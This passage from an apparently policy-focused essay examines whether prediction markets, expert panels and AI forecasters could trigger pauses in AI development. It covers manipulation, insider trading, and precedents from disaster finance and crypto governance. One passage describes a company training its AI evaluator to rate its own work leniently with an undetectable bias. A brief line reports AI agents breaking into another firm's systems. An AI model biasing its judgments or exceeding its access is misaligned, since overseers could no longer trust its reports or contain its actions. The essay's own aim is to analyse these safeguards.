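These election markets all had many traders, and the modern ones also had a steady supply of polls. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the largest test on smaller markets, using 817 on Manifold, many of them about AI. They randomly raised each market's price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. The average gap between the raised and lowered markets started at about 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

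Most of the effect therefore remained after a month. If a disaster contract behaved the same way, a single purchase that moved its price from 7% to 2% would leave it at about 3.5% a month later, too low to fire the 5% trigger. This is an extrapolation, since the sample contained few prices near 0% or 100%.

Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In markets with at least the median number, 33% of the price change was reversed within a week, against 17% in the rest. The figure was 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the others, although chance could more easily explain that difference. At the time, traders could redeem Manifold's currency only as charitable donations, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars. The average trade cost them $15.72. Prices seemed to recover somewhat faster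 in these markets, but the distortion was still visible six days later.

| Market | What moved the price | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| New York election betting, 1880–1944 | Alleged manipulation by parties and others | Usually a few days |
| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | 11 random trades | Up to 12 hours on average, about a day when two markets moved together |
| TradeSports, 2004 | Two bursts of selling | Minutes in one case, about 45 minutes in the other |
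| Intrade, 2012 | One trader's standing orders | Several hours on election day |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | A random push of five points | More than half remained after 60 days |

The difference probably comes from what traders knew independently of the price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) repeats the standard explanation that a large order moves a price because other traders cannot rule out that the buyer knows something. A 44-point fall in Bush's price with no news behind it plainly did not reflect new information, but a five-point change on an obscure question could. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the more traders adjust their own beliefs towards the price, the less of the distortion they undo, and if they adopt the price completely, they undo none of it.

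A contract on an AI disaster would be more like the obscure question, because there are no polls or past frequency to compare the price with. A manipulated fall from 7% to 4% would look like a response to a reassuring safety test. A published panel forecast might help by giving traders a comparison, as Metaculus seems to have done for Manifold.

### Do manipulators attract people who correct them?

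Hanson replies that a manipulator trades at bad prices, so anyone who trades against her expects to profit. If people expect manipulators, researching the true risk becomes more profitable, more people do it, and the price may end up more accurate than it would have been without a manipulator. Hanson and Oprea (2009) prove in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that this can happen in a model where the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. Those traders allow for her average bias, so it has no effect on prices, but her unpredictability raises the rewards for being informed.

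The argument holds only if some people can find out the truth, have money to bet and keep their winnings. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the manipulator was the best-informed person in the market, and the other traders had only weak clues. An AI lab that bet on its own safety would have a similar information advantage.

A trigger also reduces the profit from correcting a price that is too low. If a trader knows the risk is 12% and keeps buying past the 5-cent threshold, she sets off the pause, which lowers the value of her contracts. She therefore does best to stop just below the threshold. The lab only needs to keep the price under 5 cents, and no trader profits from pushing it higher.

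Hanson's argument is much stronger where the price is only advisory, or where the triggered action has little effect on the outcome, as with an audit. It would also be stronger for a pause if a sponsor paid for research into the risk, so that traders didn't have to recover the cost of that research from manipulators.

### Changing the event

Someone who controls the event that traders are forecasting can manipulate the trigger without manipulating the market price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies this problem in contracts that settle within a very short time on the price of an asset. A trader who holds the contract buys or sells the asset just before settlement so that the contract pays out. People can also bet on their own actions. US authorities are investigating a congressman for betting on his own appearances, according to BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee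 Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*.

A trigger based on AI leaderboards or benchmark scores could be manipulated. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI depend on users' votes on Arena, so a company or a bettor could try to recruit voters. A company could also hold back its strongest model until the question closed. Traders who expected this would account for it, and the forecast would accurately reflect what companies choose to reveal rather than what their strongest models can do.

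Someone could profit by betting on a disaster and then causing it. With *b* at $1 million, a person who bought the contract from 1% up to 50% would pay about $680,000 and gain $3.9 million if the disaster happened. That is a small reward for killing many people, especially for someone who might die too. The risk is more serious for the smaller events that forecasters can be scored on, such as a cyberattack that does $100 million of damage. In 2003, similar fears helped end the Policy Analysis Market, an American plan for bets on events in the Middle East. Critics said that terrorists might trade to distract attention from their real targets, although the market would not have offered bets on the place or time of attacks.

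Concealment is a more likely form of tampering. If a trigger depends on the number of AI accidents, each lab has a reason to hide its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the victim could have reported the break-in. If an accident harmed nobody outside the lab, there would be no outside victim to report it.

### Inside information

If prosecutors are right, people with secret knowledge already bet on prediction markets. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice charged a special forces soldier who allegedly knew of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Mondaq's *Betting On Trouble* reports that he allegedly placed 13 bets on Polymarket in the week before the operation and made about $409,000 on a stake of $33,000.

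A month later, in the case closest to an AI lab, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using an internal tool to look up the company's unpublished list of the year's leading searches. He allegedly risked about $2.7 million on some 25 outcomes priced as unlikely and made about $1.2 million, according to the National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs*. The information concerned searches, not AI, but staff at any lab could look up a launch date or a test score in much the same way.

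Outside evaluators would have the same opportunity. In one reported case, the suspect worked for an auditor (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). In October, Kalshi was examining a few small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026).

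Insider trades usually make a price more accurate, which is why Hanson would let lab inspectors trade. But ordinary traders lose money to insiders and may leave, which would make the price, and so the trigger, easier to manipulate. An employee who had bet on a disaster would also have a reason to neglect the safeguards against it.

For a trigger, the larger danger is an insider who has a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose an engineer knows that the risk is 12% while the market price implies 4%. With *b* at $1 million, she could expect to earn at most about $55,000 by correcting the price, and less if a pause followed. If she holds $5 million of company shares, a pause that cut their value by a tenth would cost her $500,000. She might also face prosecution for trading on confidential information.

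A company can also manipulate the trigger by choosing when to publish test results. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra within days of the tests that prompted the concern. A lab that withheld such results for two months would keep the price low without placing a bet, so market surveillance would not detect it.

Surveillance works best against traders who win suspiciously often. An outside observer picked out the Google engineer's alleged account because it had been right on 22 of 23 predictions, and anyone could see its trades on Polymarket's public ledger. A lab that bought "no" contracts on a disaster would look like any other trader who thought the disaster unlikely, and it would probably win its bet.

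### Control over the resolution

Someone has to rule on whether the event happened, and traders forecast that ruling. On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually also resolves it. Polymarket has left disputes to a vote by the holders of a crypto token, who may themselves have bet on the outcome. In 2025, after weeks of argument among traders, the token holders ruled that the jacket Volodymyr Zelensky had worn to a NATO summit was not a suit.

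Clear rules do not always prevent confusion. The Iowa contract on the 2000 election paid out on the popular vote. Rhode and Strumpf describe how Bush's price rose to nearly a dollar when television networks announced that he had won the Electoral College, although it was already apparent that he was losing the popular vote. For some hours the price was nearly the opposite of what the contract implied. A trigger tied to the price that night would have responded to the announced Electoral College result instead of the popular vote.

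Whether AI caused a disaster is much harder to judge than a vote count, and whoever controls the ruling can move the price years before any disaster. Suppose the risk of an AI-caused disaster is 12%, but traders think the panel that resolves the contract would blame AI for only one such disaster in three. The contract is then worth 4 cents, and the trigger does not fire. A lab could legally bring this about by lobbying for a narrow definition of causation or for sympathetic panel members. It would lose no money on trades, and traders would have no reason to correct the price, since 4 cents would be an accurate forecast of the ruling.

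The body could also have the opposite bias. If it blamed AI for any large cyberattack in which the attacker had used a chatbot, the market price would overstate the danger the legislature had in mind. A regulator could check for either bias by asking the resolvers to rule on past or hypothetical cases before the market opens, and publishing their rulings.

### Panels and AI forecasters

A panel has no market price to move, so a manipulator would have to influence its members or their selection. Using the median protects against one extreme forecast, but a single appointment can still decide the result when the panel is almost evenly split. Because that appointment could delay a pause, a lab would have reason to influence it, and might need only to recommend a qualified sceptic.

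Scoring forecasters on accuracy does little to deter manipulation. A forecaster who believes the risk is 12% but reports 4% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0064 (0.08²), on a question that may well never resolve "yes". A job offer from a lab could easily outweigh that penalty. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, or hope to, and others work for groups that campaign for a pause. Excluding all of them would reduce conflicts of interest but would also make the panel less knowledgeable.

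Abaluck's AI evaluators would have no shares to protect, but they would run on models made by the AI companies. A company could train its model to judge its own work leniently or its rivals' work harshly, and the bias might be too small to notice in ordinary forecasting tests. If the rule used the median of five forecasts, three evaluators would have to be biased in the same direction, whereas a single evaluator biased upward could stop every lab if the rule used the highest forecast.

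Labs would also control much of what the evaluators read. Staff could discuss an alarming result by telephone instead of writing it down, or fill the research notes with reassuring analysis. A human panel that relied on briefings from the labs would be even easier to mislead, because it could not check those briefings by reading the whole code base.

A manipulated price can also distort the other sources, because panels and forecasting bots both look at market prices. A lab that spends $55,000 on the market may therefore lower the panel's and the evaluators' forecasts too. Hiding the price from the panel and the evaluators would force the lab to corrupt each source separately, but their forecasts would lose whatever accuracy an honest price would have added.

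## What happened where forecasts or prices already set off decisions?

No forecast trigger for AI is in force, but other fields have tried similar rules. Aid agencies release money based on weather forecasts, the World Bank sold bonds that paid out once an epidemic reached a set size, and some cryptocurrency organisations let traders decide how to spend the organisations' funds.

### Aid released by a weather forecast

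Under a Red Cross *early action protocol*, a national society decides before the storm season which forecast will trigger action, what its volunteers will do and where the money will come from. Guidance from OCHA (2025), the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, similarly recommends that partners agree on the trigger and the actions in advance, and guarantee that the money can be released quickly.

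Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* describes how forecasts trigger the Malagasy Red Cross's cyclone response. The society starts preparing when any one of three forecasting centres gives a greater than 50% chance that a tropical storm or worse will make landfall within seven days. It acts in full when Madagascar's own weather service forecasts landfall within 48 to 72 hours with winds above 118 km/h. Between 48 and 24 hours before landfall, staff check the forecast again and can still stop if the cyclone has turned away, in which case the supplies go back to the warehouse. They no longer stop once volunteers have told people to expect help, because withdrawing it could cause social tension.

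The society activated the protocol on 9 February 2026, and Cyclone Gezani struck two days later. Volunteers made 600 home visits, helped run eight evacuation sites, and spread warnings that reached an estimated 80,000 to 100,000 people. They also helped other agencies give cash to 630 households before landfall. Gezani still killed at least 31 people and destroyed more than 17,000 houses. Red Cross staff contributed to the account of the response, which includes the number of people reached but no estimate of the deaths or losses that early action prevented. According to the account, two days left little time to act.

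One activation before Cyclone Gezani is weak evidence that the trigger works, since a rule that fired every week would also have fired before it. A fair test needs both the hit rate (the share of damaging cyclones that the trigger catches) and the share of activations that are false alarms. Suppose a trigger fires 12 times over several decades, catching nine of the ten damaging cyclones in that time and giving three false alarms. The hit rate is 90%, and 25% of activations are false alarms. A lower threshold might catch the tenth cyclone but add five more false alarms, raising the hit rate to 100% and the share of false alarms to 44%.

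Agencies can estimate both figures before spending anything by applying a proposed rule to old forecasts and checking which storms followed. The Netherlands Red Cross's *Anticipatory Action Trigger Design* describes building triggers from assessments of forecast skill. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipation the Malagasy way* reports that in Madagascar, the society and the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre also ran the trigger through simulations in which the weather changed unexpectedly. Volunteers practised early action as the 2024–25 season approached, before the protocol had formal approval. An AI regulator could copy the simulations and the practice, but it has no archive of AI disasters to check old forecasts against.

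The 50% threshold is also less strict than it looks, because the protocol accepts a warning from any of three centres. If one centre's forecasts are well calibrated, at least half of its warnings above 50% should come true. But when only one centre goes above 50%, it will often be because that centre has overestimated. The Red Cross can tolerate this because a warning at that stage only starts preparations, and further action has to meet a stricter condition. An AI rule that used the highest of several evaluators' forecasts would have the same upward bias, and would do more damage if it triggered a pause without a preparatory stage.

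Evacuating a town does not change a cyclone's path, so forecasters can publish an honest forecast without considering how the Red Cross will respond, and anyone can check it two days later whether or not the Red Cross acted. A pause in AI training, by contrast, would change the danger being forecast.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to the poorest countries in an epidemic. In July 2017 it arranged up to $425 million of insurance for the facility, partly by selling bonds to investors and partly through swaps with insurance companies. If an outbreak met the conditions, investors would lose some of their money and the facility would pass it on. The conditions depended on recorded cases and deaths, not on forecasts. For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet*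 (2020) gives them as follows:

- at least 250 cases in total, with confirmed cases making up more than 20% of them
- at least 250 deaths in the developing countries to which the bank lends
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases across the bank's borrowing countries, as certified by AIR Worldwide, an independent company

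A coronavirus outbreak could release at most $195.84 million, made up of all $150 million of the riskier class of bonds and swaps and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer class. Covid-19 released the full amount, but slowly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Outbreak begins in China |
| 24 March 2020 | Twelve weeks have passed |
| 31 March | Growth first meets the condition, with 4,653 recorded cases in the poorest countries |
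| 9 April | AIR Worldwide reports that growth has not met the condition |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak has met every condition |
| 24 April | First $63.34 million arrives; the poorest countries now have 35,195 recorded cases |
| 27 April | The facility divides the money among 64 countries |
| 30 September | Recipients have all the money |

Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide by the time of the negative report on 9 April, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* put the wait at four months from the start of the outbreak. Disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay (WSJ, *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*, 2020). Even after the World Bank confirmed the payout, it was unclear when the countries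 would get the money (Strohecker, *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout*, 2020).

The World Bank's defence is that the trigger fired early for the recipients, when the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's recorded cases. This defence has some merit, though recorded cases also depend on how much a country tests. But the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) also shows how quickly cases grew during the remaining delay. Recorded cases in those countries multiplied by seven and a half between 31 March and 24 April. Much of that delay came from the reporting procedure. AIR Worldwide judged each week's growth using data from the following week as well, then took three days to report, so its report came 16 days after the growth it certified.

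The facility also had a cash fund, which a steering body could release at its discretion. It paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the money moved within days of approval. The bonds had paid nothing before Covid-19. Automatic payment removed the need for a decision in 2020, but it did not deliver money faster than the discretionary fund had. The donors did well financially, paying $107.2 million in premiums for a payout of $195.84 million, but the bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

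An AI rule that required several confirmed incidents, a minimum number of deaths and an independent ruling on the cause would probably have the same fault, because it could not trigger until the slowest condition was met. A forecast could have released the pandemic money earlier if forecasters had seen the spread coming. But bondholders lost $132.5 million of principal, and investors facing such losses have good reason to insist on figures that nobody can dispute. AI companies would have the same reason to prefer recorded harm to a forecast. The facility also paid only countries that already had cases and did not pay for preparation, the main use of an early warning.

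### How MetaDAO decides

MetaDAO runs decision markets on the Solana blockchain for itself and other crypto projects. Each project has a treasury and a tradable token. People decide on a proposal by trading the token in two conditional markets, "pass" and "fail", rather than by voting. The project adopts the proposal if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the pass market than in the fail market. This is a comparison trigger that uses the token's price instead of Hanson's measure of national welfare.

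Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* describes the current rules. Anyone can write a proposal, which goes live once supporters have staked enough tokens on it. Trading lasts three days, and software then compares the three-day average prices in the pass and fail markets. The running average can move only a set amount at each update, so a last-minute spike has little effect. A proposal from outside the project's team passes if the average pass price is at least 3% above the average fail price. A proposal from the team passes unless the average pass price is more than 3% below the average fail price.

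If the token averages $1.00 in the fail market, an outsider's proposal therefore needs an average of $1.03 in the pass market, while the team's needs only $0.97. A team proposal at $0.98 passes even though traders expect it to cost holders 2%. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* raises a separate problem with the averaging, which gives prices from the first day as much weight as those from the last, when traders have had longer to study the proposal.

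Nobody has to rule on whether a proposal worked. If it passes, trades in the pass market stand and buyers hold ordinary tokens, which they can sell immediately. An AI disaster contract, by contrast, would bring a long wait for payment and an argument over how to resolve it.

By late 2026 MetaDAO's markets had decided 96 proposals, some of them large, for 14 organisations. In September 2026 Sanctum, which makes all its governance decisions through these markets, used a 72-hour market to approve burning 259 million tokens, about a quarter of its supply. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported that MetaDAO's own traders turned down a $6 million sale of discounted tokens to venture capital investors.

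The ninety-six decisions show that the mechanism works, but not that the decisions were good, because nobody learns what a token would have been worth if its market had gone the other way. The investment fund mtnCapital illustrates the difficulty. It raised about $5.2 million, and its traders then rejected one proposed investment after another. The only proposals to pass were for the fund to buy back its own tokens, until it dissolved and returned what was left. Galaxy, in an admiring report on MetaDAO, counts this as a success because investors recovered money that a conventional crypto project might have kept. That is a fair point about protecting investors, but the fund made no investments, so it is little help in judging whether markets can choose good ones.

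The method also needs decisions large enough to move the price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives choosing a mascot as an example of a decision that is too small. Many AI safety measures would be too small as well. If an extra audit lowered the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, no market could measure the difference, even if the audit were well worth its cost.

### Attempts to rob a treasury

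Galaxy describes an early attempt at manipulation in which one person allegedly spent a quarter of a million dollars trying to pass a harmful proposal, MetaDAO's Proposal 6, and failed.

A better-documented attempt came on 31 July 2026, when someone proposed that Umbra, a privacy project, transfer $1.57 million, practically its whole treasury, to the proposer's wallet. According to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*, the attacker pushed the pass price up with a series of small purchases, then sold $103,600 of tokens in the fail market to push the fail price down to $0.26. Other traders brought the pass price back below the fail price with an $86,000 sale in the pass market and 67 further trades in eight minutes. The pass price finished 17% below the fail price, and the proposal failed. The attacker had used about $135,000.

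When the proposal failed, the refund rule reversed every trade in the pass market, including the attacker's purchases. The attacker's sales in the fail market stood, so the traders who had bought those tokens at low prices kept the profit. Traders who had sold in the pass market earned nothing, but they would have kept the cash from their sales if the theft had succeeded.

A few weeks earlier, BonkDAO, another Solana project, lost over $20 million through an ordinary vote after one address supplied just enough votes for a quorum. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reported that only six others voted. On this evidence, a decision market resists theft better than a vote with very low turnout.

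The Umbra case is weaker evidence that a market would resist manipulation by an AI lab. Everyone could see how much money Umbra had and that giving it away would hurt the token, so traders did not have to wonder whether the attacker knew something they didn't. They would have to wonder if a lab bet on the safety of its own models. Solana Compass also relays a news report's judgment that even Umbra's margin of safety was not enormous.

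### The Optimism grant experiment

In 2025 Optimism, which supports a group of connected blockchains called the Superchain, compared a decision market with a committee. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and every selected project was to receive one grant of 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The aim was to increase the value of the assets users had deposited with each project on the Superchain, measured from 20 March to 12 June. Traders used play money. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

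| Project the traders chose | Increase the traders predicted | Rank given by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Below 10 |

The predictions add up to $239 million, but a commenter on the findings put the actual increase at about $31 million. That fits Optimism's statement that the forecasts were roughly $200 million too high. Rocket Pool, the traders' favourite, stayed at zero, apparently because of confusion over which deposits would count. Optimism suggests that traders using play money risked nothing by predicting too high, that the large sum used to start the markets anchored people's guesses, and that some participants traded to win grants for their own projects.

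The traders' picks still grew by about $32.5 million more than the committee's. Nearly all of that came from Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The traders picked the two best performers and also the worst. The two sides' selections differed by only three projects each, so one lucky pick could explain the result. A committee supporter complained that members had seen little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to run its usual process. Another critic, in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, objected that most of the change came from crypto price movements rather than new deposits.

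A committee handing out a fixed number of grants can use forecasts that are all too high, as long as they rank the applications correctly, but a threshold trigger needs the probability itself to be accurate. If forecasts of an AI disaster were inflated by the same factor of nearly eight, a true risk of 0.65% would be forecast as about 5%, enough to set off a pause with a 5% threshold.

Forecasters had to estimate each project's growth *if it received a grant*, but not its growth without one, so the contest favoured projects that were going to grow anyway. This flaw would matter even more for a comparison trigger. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* estimated the effect of the grants by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off, where predicted growth was almost identical. The grants at first seemed to have helped, but the effect was no longer statistically significant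 once the analysts allowed for each project's earlier trend. With five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, they could not rule out a real effect, but they had no good evidence that the winning forecasts had directed money to where it made a difference.

### Does a decision market need a gatekeeper?

Umbra's attacker made an obviously bad proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on the Ethereum Research forum, argues that subtler ones could pass, and that someone must be able to reject them before trading starts. Its examples use invented figures and a 2% margin.

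In one example, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver, but the proposal's wording lets them take the money without delivering. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.99 if it passes and the proposer does nothing. The proposer buys pass tokens at $1.02 to keep the price high enough for the proposal to pass. If sceptics sell them 4 million tokens, doing nothing loses the proposer 3 cents on each, or $120,000. That is less than the work would cost, so the proposer takes the payment and does nothing. If sceptics sell 10 million tokens, the loss from doing nothing rises to $300,000, so the proposer does the work, which makes the tokens worth what they paid. Sceptics can therefore force the proposer to deliver, but only by selling a large number of tokens.

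Vague proposals discourage sceptics from trading. Suppose a proposer keeps the details of a deal confidential, and a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad. Selling a million pass tokens would earn her $26,000 if it is bad and lose her $60,000 if it is good. Her expected loss is $8,400, so she doesn't trade, and the price stays higher than she thinks it should be. Labs hold many of the details that forecasts of AI risk depend on, and could discourage sceptics from correcting those forecasts in the same way.

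In the essay's most awkward case for AI, a company asks for a $500,000 grant renewal that is worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the token's value if the proposal fails from $1.00 to $0.965. The token would be worth $0.99 if the proposal passed, so approval now clears the 2% margin. The traders are right, because paying is better than suffering the damage. An AI lab could likewise announce that it would move its training to a country with weaker rules if a pause were ordered. If forecasters believed it, they would raise their estimate of the risk with a pause, and a comparison trigger might not fire. No trader would gain by correcting that forecast, since it would be accurate.

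The essay also discusses proposals timed to exploit decision selection bias. Its remedies include enforceable contracts, more short selling, random decisions, and reviewers who can reject vague or threatening proposals. It concedes that the reviewers would then hold the power the market was meant to replace, because they could block rival proposals and approve their own.

A commenter under the essay thinks the danger is mostly theoretical. If a project agreed to overpay someone by 1% or 2% of its value, the commenter would expect more such demands, and so would agree to sell the token at a 5% to 10% discount if the proposal passed. Those offers would help to stop the proposal. The reply is that too few holders would sell, because many like the token enough to keep it even at that discount. Nobody has measured how holders behave in such cases, and the attacks on record are cruder than the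 ones in the essay.

MetaDAO's record so far comes from markets in which people could intervene. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* describes a group of key holders, directed by MetaDAO's service company, who can remove or cancel proposals and change the software if three of them sign. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. People can also exert control by choosing the question put to a market. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a handful of people may determine how an organisation uses a decision market, even if members approve it in a routine vote.

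A legislature would decide which actions an AI trigger could set off. If it wrote the action into law, no outsider could propose a harmful one, and most of the attacks the essay describes would disappear. The threat to move abroad would remain, and whoever words the question would still have power.

### What an AI catastrophe lacks

Each of these schemes had at least one of three features: recurring events, a testable forecast, or an outcome that arrived quickly.

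| Case | Past events to learn from | Time from decision to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone protocol | Many storms, with archived forecasts | Two or three days |
| Pandemic bonds | Earlier outbreaks of the diseases covered | None, since the trigger used recorded cases |
| MetaDAO | 96 decided proposals | Tokens tradable once the three-day market closes |
| Optimism grants | One round with 22 projects | 84 days |
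| AI catastrophe | None | A year or more, and no outcome for traders who do not survive |

The results were uneven despite these advantages. Optimism's forecasts were far too high, even though it could measure the outcome within three months. The World Bank had past epidemics to study, but the payout conditions it wrote still released money late.

A regulator could copy MetaDAO and compare AI companies' share prices with and without a pause, which would give it an outcome it could measure quickly. But a share price measures what investors expect to earn. A pause that prevented a disaster could easily lower it, because most of the people it saved would own no shares in the company.

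## How should the threshold, the action and the release be set?

Legislators can copy little from companies' own safety rules. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly express acceptable risk as a capability threshold, not as a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on how well it defines the risk it will tolerate. Many of the companies' thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A forecast trigger needs a numerical threshold, and the usual way to set one is to weigh the cost of acting against the loss it prevents.

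### The level at which a pause pays

A pause is worth its cost when

probability of disaster × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the pause

The threshold is therefore

cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, a disaster that killed a million people, as in Abaluck's example, would be a loss of $10 trillion. If a pause costs $50 billion and removes half the risk, the threshold is 50 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 1%. The example rule's 5% threshold would suit a pause that cost $250 billion.

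| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The pause costs $200 billion | 4% |
| The pause removes a tenth of the risk instead of half | 5% |
| The disaster kills 100,000 people | 10% |
| The disaster kills 10 million people | 0.1% |

The share of risk that a pause removes is the hardest input to estimate. If companies resume the same plans afterwards and nobody has built better defences, the pause has only postponed the danger, and the share is close to zero. The probability also has to assume no pause, because a market price that already reflects an expected pause will be too low.

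*Dark Speculation* (2025) asks what happens if a regulator dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. In this formula, a loss estimate ten times too high causes as many needless pauses as a forecast ten times too high, but only the forecast might ever be scored.

### Why extinction makes the number unstable

A contract on "at least a million deaths" also covers much worse events. Suppose one in a hundred of these disasters killed all 340 million Americans. The average loss would rise from $10 trillion to about $44 trillion, and the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.23%. The regulator would need a good estimate of the worst 1% of disasters, which are the ones she knows least about.

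If extinction is the only harm considered, the threshold depends mostly on which lives are counted and how much each is valued. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones values the loss of everyone as the sum of individual lives, which may not match what societies will pay to prevent it. She instead infers a value per life from American spending on asteroid defence. About $3 billion cut the chance of losing the US population over ten years by roughly 1.2 in 100,000, which implies about $0.75 million per life.

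| How the loss from extinction is valued | Threshold for a $50 billion pause that removes half the risk |
|---|---|
| American lives at $0.75 million each | 0.04% a year |
| American lives at $10 million each | 0.003% a year |
| 8 billion lives at $10 million each | 0.0001% a year |

The extinction forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament come to about 0.04% a year for AI experts and 0.005% for superforecasters when spread evenly over the years to 2100. At a value of $10 million per American life, even the superforecasters' figure would keep the pause permanently on. At $0.75 million, the superforecasters' figure is far too low to start a pause, and the experts' figure is almost exactly at the threshold.

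Counting future generations would lower the threshold further. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot justify policy this way, because the same reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. This approach keeps the threshold from falling towards zero but doesn't rule out most of the range in the table.

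A legislature could avoid part of the problem by writing a fixed loss into the law for a disaster of limited size and handling extinction separately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) likewise recommends several risk thresholds, for outcomes ranging from catastrophe to extinction. The arithmetic above implies that action becomes worthwhile at a yearly extinction risk well below 10%, the level Abaluck treats as clear-cut.

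### False alarms

Forecasts fluctuate even when the danger does not. Suppose the true risk is 0.5% a year, the threshold is 1%, and the operator takes a reading every week. Let the noise in the *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of readings fall between 0.3% and 0.8%. In log-odds, the threshold is 0.70 above the true risk, or 1.4 standard deviations. A single reading will pass it about 8% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

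1 − 0.92⁵² ≈ 99%

Averaging the log-odds of four independent readings halves the noise. The threshold is then 2.8 standard deviations away, and each average passes it about 0.3% of the time. With thirteen separate four-week averages a year, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%. (A rolling average, recalculated every week, has more opportunities to fire, and the figure is about 9%.)

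Averaging delays the trigger. The last column below shows the expected loss from this delay if the risk jumps to 2% a year and a pause would halve it.

| Weeks averaged | Chance that one average is a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Expected loss from the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 99% | $2 billion |
| 2 | 2.4% | 47% | $4 billion |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3% | $8 billion |
| 8 | 0.004% | 0.03% | $15 billion |

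A pause when the true risk is 0.5% costs $50 billion and prevents $25 billion of expected loss, for a net loss of $25 billion. Waiting four weeks is worthwhile on these numbers, but not if the danger is immediate. If the whole 2% risk fell within the next month, the wait would forfeit all $100 billion of the pause's expected benefit.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which models AI safeguards on bank capital rules, suggests a hybrid in which trailing averages set the ordinary level of precaution and a sharp warning, such as a dangerous result in a capability test, tightens controls at once. A forecast trigger could likewise act immediately on any single reading above 5%. With the noise assumed here, a true risk of 0.5% would produce such a reading less than once in 10,000 years. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which proposes a system for monitoring an AI in use, also analyses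 false alarms and detection delay together, because reducing one usually increases the other.

Averaging also stops a lab from restarting a four-week count by cheaply pushing the market price down once. With a plain average of daily prices, a lab facing a price of 12% would have to hold it at 4% for about 25 of the 28 days to keep the average below 5%. Averaging log-odds gives extreme lows more weight, so an operator who does this should first take the median of each week's prices.

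Averaging over several weeks doesn't remove errors that persist from week to week. If forecasters consistently double the odds, a true risk of 0.5% looks like 1%, and about half of all readings will pass a 1% threshold however many weeks the operator averages. Errors that persist only partly also cause more false alarms. If the correlation between any two weeks' errors is 0.5, a four-week average gives a false alarm about 4% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the errors are independent. Forecasters who revise last week's number instead of starting again will produce errors of this kind.

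### Wording the question

Abaluck lists five things that every forecast question must specify. Here they are applied to the million-death disaster.

| Component | Possible wording | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The regulator orders no pause, and companies follow the plans they have filed with her | Whether the forecast already allows for a pause |
| Outcome and severity | An incident that kills at least 1 million people | Whether a near miss counts |
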